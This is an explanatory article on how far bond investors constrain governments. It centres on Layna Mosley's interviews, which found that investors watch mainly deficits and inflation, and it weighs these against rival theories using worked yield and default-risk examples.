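# Evidence that financial markets constrain only a few headline economic indicators

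## How lenders can limit what a government does

Governments borrow by selling bonds to investors. Investors who lose confidence in a government's policies can sell their bonds or demand a higher return before buying new ones, which makes the government's borrowing cost more. Political economists have debated since the 1990s how far this limits elected governments. Layna Mosley, an American political scientist who began interviewing bond investors in 1997, argued that investors press the governments of rich democracies hard on inflation and the budget deficit but leave them wide latitude over most other things, including how generous the welfare state is, who pays the taxes and what the money is spent on. A lot of later research has tested this claim.

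### Bonds, yields and spreads

A government bond is a promise to pay set sums on set dates. *The gilt (or bond) market*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the example of a ten-year British government bond (a "gilt") bought for £100 with a coupon, or yearly interest payment, of 5%. The investor gets £5 a year for ten years and then the £100 back. Governments constantly need buyers for new bonds, even when they balance their budgets, because old bonds keep falling due. In 2026/27 the British government expects to borrow £137bn to cover the gap between spending and revenue, and a further £141bn to repay maturing gilts. The buyers are mostly pension funds, insurers and banks, at home and abroad. They can resell a bond before it matures for whatever the next buyer will pay.

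The coupon on an ordinary bond never changes, so when investors want a better return, the price has to fall. In the BBC's *Government borrowing, bonds and yields explained*, a bond that pays £10 a year yields 10% to someone who buys it at £100, 12.5% at £80 and 8% at £125. These yields are the annual payment divided by the price, and they leave out the repayment at the end. Investors normally quote the yield to maturity, which includes it. *Fixed Income Investments*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a $1,000 ten-year bond that pays 3%. After a year, new bonds pay 4%, and the old bond sells for $925. Its buyer collects $30 a year for nine years and gains $75 when the government repays the full $1,000, for a total return of 4% a year.

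When the price of an old bond falls, its holder bears the loss, and the government goes on paying the same coupon. But the government has to offer a higher rate at its next auction, because nobody will accept 5% on a new bond if an equivalent old one yields 6%. The yield is therefore both the annual return investors require and the government's cost of new borrowing.

Yields also move for reasons that have little to do with lenders' opinion of a government. The St. Louis Fed's *Why do bond prices and interest rates move in opposite directions* (2023) compares a five-year US Treasury note bought in May 2020, which paid 0.34%, with one bought three years later, which paid 3.58%. In between, the US central bank had raised its own interest rate from near zero to more than 5%, so not all of the 324 basis point rise in the note's rate reflected lenders' views of the American budget (a basis point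 is one hundredth of a percentage point). Researchers mostly use the spread instead, the gap between one government's yield and that of a benchmark such as Germany or the United States. If Italy paid 3.6% and Germany 2.8%, the Italian spread would be 80 basis points, and it would stay at 80 if world interest rates pushed both yields up by a full point.

Another measure is the price of credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, or 1%, protecting $10 million of government bonds costs $100,000 a year. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the seller would have to cover the other 60%. A price of 1% a year then corresponds to a default probability of about 1.7% a year (1 divided by 0.6), if one ignores the extra that sellers charge for bearing the risk.

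### What can go wrong for a lender

Default risk is the risk that the government does not repay in full and on time. Inflation risk is the risk that it repays in money that buys less. If a bond pays 3% in a year when prices rise by 5%, its holder loses about 2% of purchasing power. Foreign holders also face currency risk. A Japanese fund that earns 5% on a gilt while the pound falls by 10% against the yen ends the year about 5.5% down in yen. Governments can remove some of these risks by contract, as Britain does by selling index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation.

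Which risk matters most depends a good deal on the currency a government borrows in. If its own central bank issues that currency, the bank can always create the money to repay, which makes default less likely and inflation more likely. A member of the euro area cannot do this alone. Italian and German bonds both pay in euros, so the spread between them mostly reflects default risk and how easily investors can sell each bond. The spread between British and American bonds mixes all three risks, so a rise in it does not by itself show which one investors are worried about.

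### From a judgement to a change of policy

Researchers study a sequence that begins when investors form a view of a policy, or of the people carrying it out. If the view is bad, they sell the government's bonds or bid less at the next auction, and the yield rises. The government then changes the policy, or keeps it and pays the higher rate. Any step can fail. Investors may not notice the policy, or may think it has no bearing on their returns. Even if they push the yield up, the government may decide that the policy is worth the extra cost.

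Britain in the autumn of 2022 is the usual example of the whole sequence. Liz Truss's government announced a large fiscal stimulus, mainly tax cuts, while disregarding its own fiscal rules and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official budget forecaster. According to the Institute for Government, that combination made investors doubt the government's credibility and expect more inflation. Within four weeks the government had reversed most of the package and Truss had announced her resignation. The episode is good evidence that the whole sequence can happen quickly, but much weaker evidence about what triggered it, because the extra borrowing and the disregard for the forecaster came at the same time.

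Lenders can also limit a government even when yields don't move, because a finance minister who expects investors to react badly may never announce the policy. A flat yield can therefore mean that investors are indifferent or that the minister is cautious, which is one reason to look at interviews and policy records alongside prices.

### What a higher yield costs

How much does a government pay if it decides to carry on? Take a government with debt of 100% of GDP that refinances one seventh of it each year, and suppose its yield rises by half a percentage point and stays there. Only the refinanced part pays the new rate, so the extra cost in year *t* is

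extra interest = debt × rise in yield × *t*/7, up to year 7.

Suppose a government's debt is 100% of GDP, one-seventh of it is refinanced each year, and the interest rate on refinanced debt rises by 0.5 percentage points. The extra interest in the first year is 100% × 0.5% × 1/7, or about 0.07% of GDP. It rises to 0.14% in the second year and 0.5% by the seventh, when the whole debt has been refinanced. This calculation leaves out new borrowing, which makes little difference at first. A deficit of 3% of GDP would add 0.015% of GDP in the first year.

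Real governments are close to this example, though they vary. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026*, which covers 38 mostly rich countries, puts central governments' bond debt at 83% of GDP in 2025 and interest payments at 3.3%. The average time to maturity is 8 years, ranging from 4.25 years in Türkiye to 13.7 in Korea. The average country refinances about 7% of GDP a year. The figure for the OECD as a whole should reach 19% in 2026, but the United States alone accounted for 70% of all refinancing in 2025. A half-point rise in yields would therefore cost between 0.035% and 0.095% of GDP in the first year.

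Half a percent of GDP a year is a substantial addition to an interest bill of 3.3%, but it builds up slowly, and much of it comes after the next election. Over a four-year term, the government in the example would pay about 0.7% of GDP in total, or less than 0.2% a year on average. A government that cares enough about a policy can afford that, so a rise in yields that is easy to detect statistically need not change what governments do.

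If investors instead come to doubt that they will be repaid and stop buying at any yield the government can afford, the government in the example would have to find 14% of GDP within the year to repay maturing bonds. This danger grows as debt maturities get shorter. The OECD reports that many governments have lately been selling fewer long-term bonds because they have become expensive, which means these governments have to refinance more often.

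### Mobile capital and the welfare state

The suspicion that governments must please the owners of capital predates the argument about bond markets. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, wrote in 1977 of the "privileged position of business", a phrase that Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies to Elon Musk's dealings with the state government of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a factory. Officials need jobs and investment but cannot order firms to supply them, so they have to offer inducements. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) turned the claim into a formal model and found it only partly true. If the state taxes only the profits that owners take out and consume, at a rate that never changes, owners face the same tax rate whether they consume now or later. They therefore have no reason to invest less, and the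 state can give the revenue to wage earners. Once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. But owners do invest less while they expect such a policy and it has not yet taken effect. Bond investors trade on expectations every day, so if something similar applies to them, bond prices should move before a policy takes effect.

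For a quarter of a century after the Second World War, most investors could not easily act on such expectations by moving their money abroad. Obstfeld (2021), in *The global capital market reconsidered*, traces this to the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which tied currencies to the dollar and let governments restrict flows of capital across borders. A country can have only two of three things: interest rates set for domestic needs, a fixed exchange rate, and open capital markets (economists call this the monetary trilemma). With exchange rates fixed, capital controls gave governments some freedom over interest rates. Harry Dexter White, who led the American side of the negotiations, also wanted governments to be able to stop capital from fleeing "the burdens of social legislation".

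Money got past the capital controls, partly disguised as payments for trade and partly through a market in dollar deposits in London, and by March 1973 the system of fixed exchange rates had ended. Governments could then open their capital markets and still set their own interest rates, but this does not explain why they chose to open them. Obstfeld attributes much of that choice to lobbying by banks and multinationals, rivalry between financial centres and free-market ideology. Britain abolished its controls in 1979, continental Western Europe dismantled most of its own by the end of the 1980s, and the industrial countries removed nearly all the remaining ones over the 1990s. By then, capital mobility, the ease with which investors can move money from one country to another, was higher than at any time since the Second World War.

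Scholars now began to study White's worry, and one group expected governments' policies to converge. Paulette Kurzer argued that mobile business and finance were undermining the bargains between unions, employers and the state in small European countries. Philip Cerny argued that welfare states were turning into "competition states", which shape policy to attract investment. On this view, if owners can leave, governments have to offer them lower taxes, smaller public sectors and looser labour markets, whichever party is in office. In 1994 David Andrews proposed the related "capital mobility hypothesis". According to E-International Relations' *Class Matters*, he held that mobile finance has a structural power over states that narrows the policies open to them. Other writers in the same tradition expected the effect to be stronger in developing countries, which are short of capital and find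 it harder to borrow.

Geoffrey Garrett, Duane Swank and Carles Boix disagreed with the convergence writers, citing policy records that showed rich democracies had stayed different from one another as capital became mobile. They did not deny that investors could leave, but Garrett argued that they often have less reason to leave than the convergence writers supposed, because public spending can provide things investors value, such as trained workers and social peace. Swank put more weight on domestic political institutions, which in some countries give defenders of the welfare state considerable power. Boix put more weight on the different ways left and right parties try to raise growth.

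This debate is difficult partly because the word "capital" covers investors with different interests. A manufacturer deciding where to build cares about corporate tax and the rules on dismissing workers, while a bondholder wants to be repaid on time in money that has kept its value. Evidence that one of them reacts to a policy does little to show whether the other will.

### Strength and breadth

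"How constrained are governments?" also conflates two quantities that can vary independently, the strength of a constraint and its breadth. Strength is how heavily investors penalize a government for departing from what they want on a policy they watch. Breadth is how many policies they watch and price.

Mosley's claim about rich democracies describes a strong but narrow constraint. Two governments might each raise their deficit by 2% of GDP, one to pay for pensions and the other to cut taxes. If investors add 40 basis points to both yields, they are charging a good deal for the deficit but nothing for how it is used. Greece after 2010 shows a constraint that was both strong and broad. Private investors had largely stopped lending, and the euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund that replaced them attached conditions on pensions, wages and labour law as well as on the deficit.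 Because these were official lenders setting terms by contract, the case shows how far lenders' demands can reach, but not what bond investors would have asked for. Britain in the 1950s comes closer to a weak and narrow constraint, since capital controls blocked most ways of moving money abroad and the remaining pressure fell mainly on the exchange rate.

A weak and broad constraint is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose investors watch twenty policies and add three basis points to the government's interest rate for each one they dislike. With debt of 100% of GDP, a government that adopts one disliked policy pays an extra 0.03% of GDP a year once all its debt has turned over, too little for a minister to notice. A government elected to change all twenty pays an extra 0.6%. Small effects from individual reforms therefore do not necessarily show that investors leave governments free,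 since many small effects in the same direction can add up.

The findings of Garrett, Swank and Boix fit more than one of these patterns. A generous welfare state may have survived open capital markets because investors demand little extra interest whatever a government does, or because they demand much more for deficits and inflation but ignore the policies behind them. Policy records alone cannot show which explanation is right. Mosley asked investors what they looked at, and attributed their narrow focus to the cost of collecting information on many countries at once.

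## Why bond investors might watch only a few numbers

In *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003), Mosley argued that financial markets constrain rich democracies strongly because investors can move their money easily and judge governments by the same criteria. In Mosley's account, the constraint covers only a few indicators because following more policies would cost investors more than it earned them.

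### Why investors react together

A fund that dislikes a government's budget can sell the government's bonds within minutes and buy another country's, but this alone need not move the price much. If half the holders of a bond think a new policy will hurt them and the other half think it will help, the first half can sell to the second at roughly the same price. The yield rises sharply only when most investors want to sell at the same time, so they need to agree on what a bad policy is.

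Bond investors agree about inflation because nearly everyone who holds an ordinary bond loses when prices rise faster than expected. Staffa and Schweinitz (2023) point out that a government gains from such a surprise at its existing bondholders' expense, but the gain should not last, because bondholders then want compensation for inflation when they lend again. Large deficits worry the same investors, since a government with too much debt may be tempted to let inflation reduce the debt's real value or, in a worse case, not to repay it. Most investors therefore react the same way to a bad figure for either inflation or the deficit.

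### What one more policy costs to follow

Mosley's argument about breadth starts by counting the facts an investor has to follow. Five indicators per country come to 25 facts for five countries and 100 for twenty. Adding twenty supply-side policies per country (the rules and programmes that shape particular markets or groups, such as labour law) would raise the total for twenty countries to 500.

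Each additional fact would also take investors more work to gather and interpret. Statistical offices publish inflation and deficit figures on known dates and in roughly comparable form. A new law on dismissing workers is a long text in the local language, its effect depends on courts and employers, and no single number summarizes it.

What does an investor get for the trouble? That depends heavily on how likely the government is to default, as an illustration with invented figures shows. A fund holds £100 million of a government's bonds and would lose 60% of it in a default. Suppose that following one more indicator, say the rules on early retirement, would let the fund avoid a tenth of its expected loss by selling in time. Then

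value of the indicator = 10% × £60 million × probability of default.

The default premium is the part of a bond's yield that covers the expected loss from default. It equals 60% times the probability of default, as with a credit default swap.

| Probability of default in a year | Expected loss | Value of the indicator | Whole default premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £6,000 | £600 | 0.6 basis points |
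| 0.5% | £300,000 | £30,000 | 30 basis points |
| 5% | £3 million | £300,000 | 300 basis points |

If following the indicator costs £30,000 a year in analyst time, the fund should follow it only where the probability of default is above 0.5%. For a government as safe as the one in the first row, the £600 would barely pay for a day's reading.

Spreading money across countries lowers the indicator's value further. If the fund put £5 million into each of twenty countries instead, the indicator would be worth £30 in a safe country and £15,000 in a risky one, but following it would cost as much as before. Capital mobility makes spreading easier, so it may reduce the number of indicators investors watch, even as it strengthens their reaction to those they do watch.

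Investors don't each have to do their own research. A rating agency or research firm can study early retirement once and sell the result to a thousand funds, and a fund with £10 billion in one country's bonds has a hundred times as much reason to study it as the fund in the example. This weakens the part of the argument that rests on the cost of research. But low default risk also limits how much the information can move the price. If everyone learned for free that a policy had raised the probability of default by half, from 0.01% to 0.015%, the yield should rise by 0.3 basis points. On debt of 100% of GDP, this would cost the government 0.003% of GDP a year once it had refinanced the whole debt.

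This limit holds only while investors think default is very unlikely whatever the government does. A policy that convinced them the probability of default had risen from 0.01% to 1% would add about 60 basis points to yields. The argument therefore assumes that in rich democracies no ordinary dispute over pensions or labour law could raise the risk of default a hundredfold. Breen, McMenamin and colleagues describe this premise in similar terms in *Daily Judgement*, where the strong-but-narrow view holds that advanced economies are so stable and creditworthy that investors have no real concern about repayment. Emerging markets often do not meet this condition, and several euro-area governments did not meet it after 2010. The theory is therefore safer to read as applying to governments whose default seems remote than to rich countries in general.

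Inflation stays on the list even where default is almost unthinkable. One extra percentage point of inflation costs the fund about £1 million of purchasing power in a year. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected loss is £100,000, and an indicator that helps the fund avoid a tenth of that loss is worth £10,000. The deficit costs little to follow and is relevant to both inflation and default risk.

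Supply-side policies can affect inflation too. For example, a law that raises wages may raise prices. An investor who watches the inflation figure sees the combined effect of that law and every other one without reading any of them. This saves a lot of work, but the investor learns about the law only after it has begun to affect inflation.

### Fund managers' incentives

Most of the money in bond markets is invested by fund managers on behalf of clients. Clients compare a manager with her rivals and with a benchmark, usually an index of many governments' bonds weighted by market value. Suppose Italy makes up 10% of the index, and a manager who distrusts an Italian reform holds only 8%. If Italian bonds then return five percentage points more than the rest, she trails the index by 0.1 points. If they return five points less, she beats it by the same amount. Trailing the index may matter more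 to her than beating it, because clients tend to forgive a loss that every fund has suffered and question one that only their own fund has. Research that would lead her away from the index therefore has to be worth more than it costs.

Some investors simply replicate a benchmark index. Moretti, Pandolfi and colleagues (2025) include a group of these passive investors in their model of emerging-market government bonds. Such investors have no use for information about labour law. They also impose little discipline on deficits, because a government that issues more bonds usually gains weight in the index. Benchmarks may therefore weaken market discipline as well as limit it to fewer indicators.

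Short horizons particularly discourage investors from watching supply-side policy. Reforms of labour and product markets typically take a couple of years or more to produce benefits, while clients may review a fund manager every quarter. She can still profit from spotting a good reform early, but only if other investors recognise its merits and bid up the bonds before her next review. If she expects them to look only at inflation and the deficit, she does best to focus on those too.

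This last step explains why investors behave alike better than it explains what they look at. If her rivals had all been watching pension reform, the same manager would have had every reason to watch it too. Rankings and benchmarks can keep a convention going once investors have settled on one, but costs and risks have to explain why they settled on inflation and deficits. If a crisis gave investors a good reason to watch something else as well, the same incentives would spread the new habit quickly. Managers also have some incentive to differ, because a manager who wants to beat her rivals has to know something they don't. Hedge funds specialize in this, and a few of them with enough money could move a price that everyone else ignored.

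### When investors don't know which way to trade

Mosley, Paniagua and Wibbels (2020), in *Moving markets?*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on the cost of information. They argue that the standard model economists and finance professionals use gives few clear predictions about what reforms to labour markets, corporate taxation and product standards will do, although some observers had claimed that investors are very attentive to these areas. If investors can't tell whether a reform is good or bad for a bond, they will not react to it systematically, however closely they read about it.

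The model has three equations, for output, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. A simple textbook version is

- demand: *y* = *A* − *a* × *r*
- inflation: *π* = last year's inflation + *b* × (*y* − *y\**)
- the central bank: *r* = *r\** + *c* × (*π* − target)

Here *y* is output, *r* is the interest rate minus inflation, and *y\** is capacity, the most the economy can produce without inflation rising. *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, including public spending, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive numbers that measure how strongly each variable responds. The rate at which demand equals capacity is *r\** = (*A* − *y\**)/*a*.

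If a government borrows to spend an extra 1% of GDP, *A* rises by 1, output exceeds capacity, inflation rises and the central bank raises its rate. If *a* equals 1, *r\** rises by one percentage point. Anyone who uses the model expects higher interest rates, and so lower prices for existing bonds.

A law that makes it easier to dismiss workers may raise capacity, since firms hire more readily when they can reverse the decision, though this takes time and layoffs can begin at once. Demand could rise or fall, because workers who fear for their jobs may save more, while firms that expect to grow may invest more. If capacity eventually rises by 0.5% of GDP, a 0.2% rise in demand would lower *r\** by 0.3 points, while a 0.8% rise would raise it by 0.3 points. The law may also make wages more flexible, which changes *b*, and it may enlarge the tax base, which lowers default risk. An investor would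 need a fairly precise estimate of each effect to know whether to buy or sell.

A corporate tax cut funded by government borrowing is an easier case, because the model has clear implications for the borrowing. The argument covers only the part of a reform that does not affect the budget.

The 2003 book assumed that investors have clear preferences about policy but that acting on many of them is not worth the cost. In the 2020 article, investors have no common preference to act on. If cost stops investors, cheaper information or a riskier borrower should make them react to labour law. Neither change should make much difference if ambiguity stops them, since a fund with £300,000 at stake still would not know which way to trade.

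The ambiguity argument is strongest for labour law in general and weaker for any particular bill, because an investor who has read the bill has information that the model leaves out. A reform that plainly raises the pension age, for example, has a fairly clear effect on future deficits. Investors might agree about each reform but approve of some and disapprove of others. The average reaction would then be close to zero, even though individual governments faced real pressure. A test for a systematic reaction, like the one Mosley and colleagues ran on 47 reforms, could miss this pressure unless the researchers sorted the reforms correctly beforehand. The argument also assumes that investors reason as the model describes. If most of them believed that looser labour law is good for bonds, prices would rise after such a reform even if the belief were wrong.

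### Watching politics before policy

The rival theory starts from the fact that statistics arrive late. An inflation figure describes a month that has already ended, and a deficit figure often describes a year. Breen and colleagues add that investors broadly agree on what these figures mean, so prices reflect them very quickly. An investor who waits for the release learns the figures when everyone else does. To get ahead, she has to forecast them, which gives her reason to watch politics, because the figures depend on policy and policy depends on who holds power.

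Bernhard and Leblang argue in *Democratic Processes and Financial Markets* that the uncertainty created by democratic competition can cause sharp changes in currency, bond and share prices, and they examine when political events have this effect. One condition is that the outcome is at least partly unexpected, because prices already reflect what investors expect. Suppose investors would add 40 basis points to the yield if a certain party won an election. If they give it a 50% chance, the yield already includes 20 of those points and rises by the other 20 when the party wins. If they give it a 90% chance, a win adds only 4. A small reaction on election night may therefore mean that investors don't care who governs, or that they care but expected the result.

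Breen and colleagues extend the argument beyond elections, because reshuffles, resignations, corruption scandals and cabinet collapses also change the odds of who will make policy next year. They derive three hypotheses about news. News of political competition should track bond prices more closely than news of economic policy does. News of macroeconomic policy should also track them, because it helps investors anticipate the headline figures. News of microeconomic policy should matter less, because its consequences are less immediate. They also expect economic policy to matter more in a financial crisis, and politics to matter more when a governing party is in turmoil. Mosley could accept most of this, but her theory conflicts with the first hypothesis because it holds that investors in rich democracies have largely lost interest in political differences.

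Investors can follow a wide range of information and still demand higher yields over only a few things, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Suppose one candidate in a leadership contest would borrow more than the other, and yields rise whenever she gains ground. If investors object only to the borrowing, she can avoid the higher yields by credibly promising to hold the deficit down, and then divide the spending however she likes. The constraint on her is narrow even though investors follow every poll. If they also object to her plans for labour law, that promise will not be enough and the constraint is broad. Yields could rise by the same amount in both cases. Breen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not distinguish between types of political risk, so a correlation between political news and bond prices cannot by itself show whether the constraint is narrow or broad.

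Party labels are easy to follow, so by Mosley's own reasoning investors should use them wherever they help predict inflation or deficits. Under her theory, investors will ignore politics only if labels have become poor predictors in rich democracies. If investors overestimate how informative labels are, a cautious left-wing government will pay higher interest because investors expect deficits it never meant to run, at least until its first budgets show otherwise.

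### What each account predicts

| Event | Information is too costly | Investors don't know which way to trade | Politics precedes policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected deficit rises | Yields rise | Yields rise | Yields rise, partly in advance, on political news |
| A safe borrower changes its labour law | Little or no reaction | No consistent direction | Weaker reaction than to budget news |
| A risky borrower makes the same change | Yields move in the direction investors prefer | No consistent direction | No specific prediction |
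| A party unexpectedly wins an election, with no change in expected inflation or deficits | Little or no reaction | No specific prediction | Yields move if investors care about other policies too |
| Following policies becomes cheaper | Investors react to more of them | Little change | Prices move sooner |

If bond prices barely moved after a Danish labour reform, that would fit both of Mosley's explanations and be only weak evidence against the rival theory. The same reform in a country that investors thought might default would be more informative, because only the cost explanation predicts a clear reaction there. The best test of the rival theory would be a surprise election result that changed the governing party but not forecasts of inflation and borrowing. Such results are rare, since parties that differ on labour law usually differ on the budget too.

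## What bond investors say they watch

A fall in bond prices often doesn't show what investors disliked. Asking them can help if they know why they trade as they do and are willing to say so. Mosley began asking investors in 1997, as a graduate student. She recalls in *Reflections* (2019) that she had read two books, Beth Simmons's *Who Adjusts?* and Kurzer's *Business and Banking*, which suggested that financial markets disliked left-leaning governments. In a seminar, she asked whether anyone had evidence that investors really thought this. She first tried to answer the question with a statistical paper on government partisanship and short-term capital flows, which she now calls "incredibly rotten". She then did interviews, which went into her first peer-reviewed article, *Room to Move* (2000).

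### The interviews of 1997 and 1998

Mosley held 64 interviews, in a main round from January to June 1997 and a second round in October 1998. She divided the main round between London and Frankfurt, with short trips to Basel, Brussels and Paris. She found investors through professional directories, word of mouth and financial journalists, and wrote to them by post. About 40% of those she approached agreed to meet her.

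The interviews were open-ended, so investors could describe in their own words how they assessed governments. This helps show what they pay attention to. If a questionnaire lists labour law, investors may agree that it matters even if they rarely think about it. But an investor who discusses a country at length without mentioning labour law probably doesn't think about it much.

Mosley had planned to compare investors in bonds and shares with firms that build plants abroad. She dropped the firms, partly because those she could visit had all chosen to come to Britain and so were an unusual group. Her results concern only people who buy government bonds.

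She tabulated the answers from 38 interviews as percentages. Each percentage is a share of the investors who raised a subject, so the base changes from one subject to the next. In numbers of people, the results look like this:

| Subject | Investors who raised it | Investors to whom it mattered | Share of those who raised it | Share of all 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government deficit | 29 | 28 | 97% | 74% |
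| Inflation | 27 | 25 | 93% | 66% |
| How governments spend | 29 | 9 | 31% | 24% |
| Labour and structural policy | 21 | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Who governs | 18 | 1 | 6% | 3% |

Of the 38 investors, 20 never raised the question of who governs. If all 20 privately cared about it, the total who cared would be 21, or 55%. The same assumption gives 50% for labour and structural policy and 47% for how governments spend. If everyone who didn't raise the deficit or inflation was indifferent to it, the deficit would still matter to 74% of the investors and inflation to 66%. The two headline indicators therefore rank highest whatever the silent investors thought.

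The table is good evidence that most of these investors put deficits and inflation first, but weaker evidence that nobody who could move a price cared about anything else. Even if the 18 investors who talked about who governs had been a random sample, finding that 1 of the 18 cared would be compatible with a true share as high as 27%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The table also counts every investor equally, however much money each one manages. If the one who cared managed £50 billion and the other 17 managed £1 billion each, he would control about three quarters of the group's money.

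The answers on spending fit the thesis least well. Nine of the 29 investors who raised the subject thought it mattered how a government divides its spending, which is too many to dismiss. They may have been thinking about future deficits. Pension promises grow as a population ages, for example, while a new road costs money once and may later bring in revenue, so two governments with the same deficit this year could have quite different deficits in ten years. An investor who reasons this way is using the composition of spending to forecast the headline deficit. This doesn't amount to objecting to a generous welfare state, but it could still make some kinds of welfare spending more expensive than others.

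Only 2 of the 38 investors mentioned default risk. This supports the premise of Mosley's cost argument, that lenders to safe governments have little reason to study policies that mainly affect the chance of default. It also limits how far the other answers generalize, because investors who aren't thinking about default can't tell us much about what they would look at if they were.

### Disliking a policy without pricing it

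Investors can disapprove of a policy and still ignore it when they trade. In *Financial Market Influence in Developed Nations*, a chapter of her 2003 book later published online, Mosley (2010) quotes an investor who thought most people in the industry opposed big government and preferred private provision. But "in terms of the way the market moves, it doesn't make any difference", the investor said. The same investor thought micro-policies greatly affected citizens' lives but had little effect on the markets.

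If this investor is right, we can infer little about bond prices from financiers' politics. Even if a survey found that 90% of fund managers would vote for lower taxes and smaller government, a large welfare state might still pay nothing extra to borrow. The managers' views could have other effects, for instance through party donations or lobbying, but those effects would not depend on capital being mobile.

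The remark doesn't show whether cost or ambiguity better explains why investors watch so few indicators. A fund manager may dislike big government on political grounds without predicting anything about bond returns. To separate the explanations, an interviewer would have to ask whether the manager would know which way to trade if given a free, reliable report on every new labour law.

### The Maastricht Treaty as a yardstick

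Many investors judged deficits against a limit of 3% of GDP. The limit came from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, in which members of the European Union set conditions for joining the planned single currency. Governments were also not supposed to have debt above 60% of GDP, and their inflation rates had to be within 1.5 percentage points of the rates in the three best-performing countries. Some of the people Mosley interviewed applied the 3% limit even to Canada, which had no prospect of joining the currency.

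Bondholders had an obvious reason to watch the deficit limit in a country that did want to join the euro. Suppose that in early 1997 an Italian ten-year bond yielded one percentage point more than a German one, and that investors expected this spread to disappear if Italy joined. A one-point fall in the Italian bond's yield would raise its price by about 7%. European leaders would choose the first members in 1998, largely on the figures for 1997. A deficit of 3.4% instead of 3.0% would barely affect Italy's ability to repay, but it could make investors less likely to get the 7% gain.

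This can't explain Canada. Nor is 3% a natural limit for any country's deficit. If GDP grows at a steady rate in money terms, a government that always runs the same deficit ends up with a debt ratio of roughly

debt ratio = deficit ÷ growth rate of GDP.

If a country runs a deficit of 3% of GDP and grows 5% a year, its debt settles at 60% of GDP, the treaty's other limit. At 3% growth, it settles at 100%. A country with debt of 90% of GDP and growth of 5% could run a deficit of 4.5% without raising its debt ratio. Canada's debt was well above 60% of GDP in 1997, so an analyst using Canadian figures would have had no particular reason to arrive at 3%.

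Investors probably used the 3% deficit threshold, which came from a treaty between governments, because it saved them from working out what counted as a large deficit for each country. It was also useful to know that other investors had the same threshold in mind. If investors all expect each other to sell at 3.1%, a fund manager has good reason to care about that number even if she thinks it is arbitrary.

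Governments therefore helped to set the criteria by which investors judged them. The Canadian example is good evidence that they influenced the threshold, but weaker evidence that they influenced the choice of indicators. Bondholders had worried about inflation and public debt long before 1992, and the treaty's negotiators knew it. Governments could make one particular deficit look acceptable and a slightly higher one look like a failure, but this doesn't show that a treaty about unemployment would have led investors to judge them on unemployment instead.

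A precise threshold also gives governments a reason to improve the number by any available means. In 1997 the French state took over pension obligations from France Télécom, the state-controlled telephone company, in return for roughly half a percent of GDP. The payment reduced that year's deficit, but the state would have to pay the pensions for decades. An investor who looked only at the headline figure would have seen an improvement. When markets constrain only a few indicators, governments can remain free to choose their accounting as well as their policies.

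### What the timing did to the answers

Most of the interviews took place in the months when European governments were trying to meet the treaty's conditions on deficits and inflation, so it is not surprising that investors in London and Frankfurt talked about both. What Mosley measured may have been partly a general habit of bond investors and partly a reaction to the news in 1997. The use of the 3% figure for Canada suggests that the treaty had also affected how investors thought about countries outside Europe.

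Interviews held after May 1998, when European leaders had chosen the euro's first members, are better evidence of a general habit, but the second round was short. Mosley recalls that it came right after the Asian financial crisis and let her look more closely at how investors assess emerging markets, so the answers about rich countries probably draw heavily on the first round.

Labour won the British election on 1 May 1997, and the left won in France a month later. These victories offered a chance to ask investors whether they cared who governed, but Labour had already promised to keep to the Conservatives' spending totals for two years. Within a week of the election, it also gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. An investor who said he was unconcerned by a Labour victory may have meant that parties don't matter, or that this party had promised not to do the things he would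 have minded. The second meaning is still compatible with markets constraining only a few indicators, since Labour mainly gave up freedom over the budget and inflation. But it doesn't show how investors would have reacted to a left-wing party that made no such promises.

Mosley now thinks that she should perhaps have reported the political and economic situation at the time of each interview. An investor who dismissed the importance of elections in January 1997 was making a prediction about Labour, but by June he would have been describing something he had just seen.

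### Who talked, and how they talked

If Mosley's 64 interviews represent 40% of the people she approached, she approached about 160 and did not meet about 96 of them. If labour policy mattered to 10% of those she interviewed, as in the table, it would have to matter to about 77% of the rest to matter to a majority of everyone she approached. That seems unlikely, but a smaller bias is plausible. Funds that profit from studying what others ignore have good reason not to explain their methods to a visitor, and they are also the funds most likely to follow labour law. Mosley says that in retrospect she would have given more information about how she recruited people and who did and did not agree to meet her.

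Mosley took notes during and immediately after each meeting but made no recordings. Recording didn't really occur to her, and she also remembers worrying that it would change the tone of the conversation. She had promised confidentiality, so the article cites interviews by number and lists only their dates and the financial institutions. This makes it hard for others to check how she classified the answers. For example, an investor might say that a left-wing government would be fine as long as it kept spending down. One reader might classify him as indifferent to who governs, and another as expecting more spending from the left unless it promises otherwise. With only 18 people in that row, reclassifying four such answers would raise the share from 6% to 28%.

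Mosley had little training in interviewing. Her advisers suggested that she "talk to people", and the experience led her to edit *Interview Research in Political Science* (2013). Nearly everyone she interviewed was male, and she thinks being a young woman probably sometimes helped, because senior men were eager to explain to her how things worked. This may have made them more forthcoming, but people who explain their trade to a newcomer tend to describe how it is supposed to work, which for bond investors means watching inflation and deficits.

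### What people say and what they trade on

Interviews with fund managers will tend to understate how much detailed information about policy reaches the market, even when the managers answer honestly. A manager might truthfully say that she looks only at the expected deficit. But if her forecast comes from an economist who revised it because of the government's pension bill, the bill affects the price of the bond even though she has never heard of it. Rating agencies can have the same effect if a manager follows a rating without asking what went into it.

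If the pension bill affects the yield only by raising the expected deficit, the constraint is still narrow, because the government can keep the bill and save the same amount elsewhere. But an investor who has only a forecast can't tell whether the bill also affects the yield in other ways.

People may also be wrong about their own behaviour. An investor can sincerely believe that elections don't affect him and still sell a little faster when the left is ahead in the polls. An interview would miss this, while a trading record would show the sale but not the reason for it. It therefore helps that *Room to Move* combined the interviews with statistical analysis of interest rates. Mosley describes the two sets of results as rather consistent, and thinks the statistics probably helped the journal's reviewers trust the interviews.

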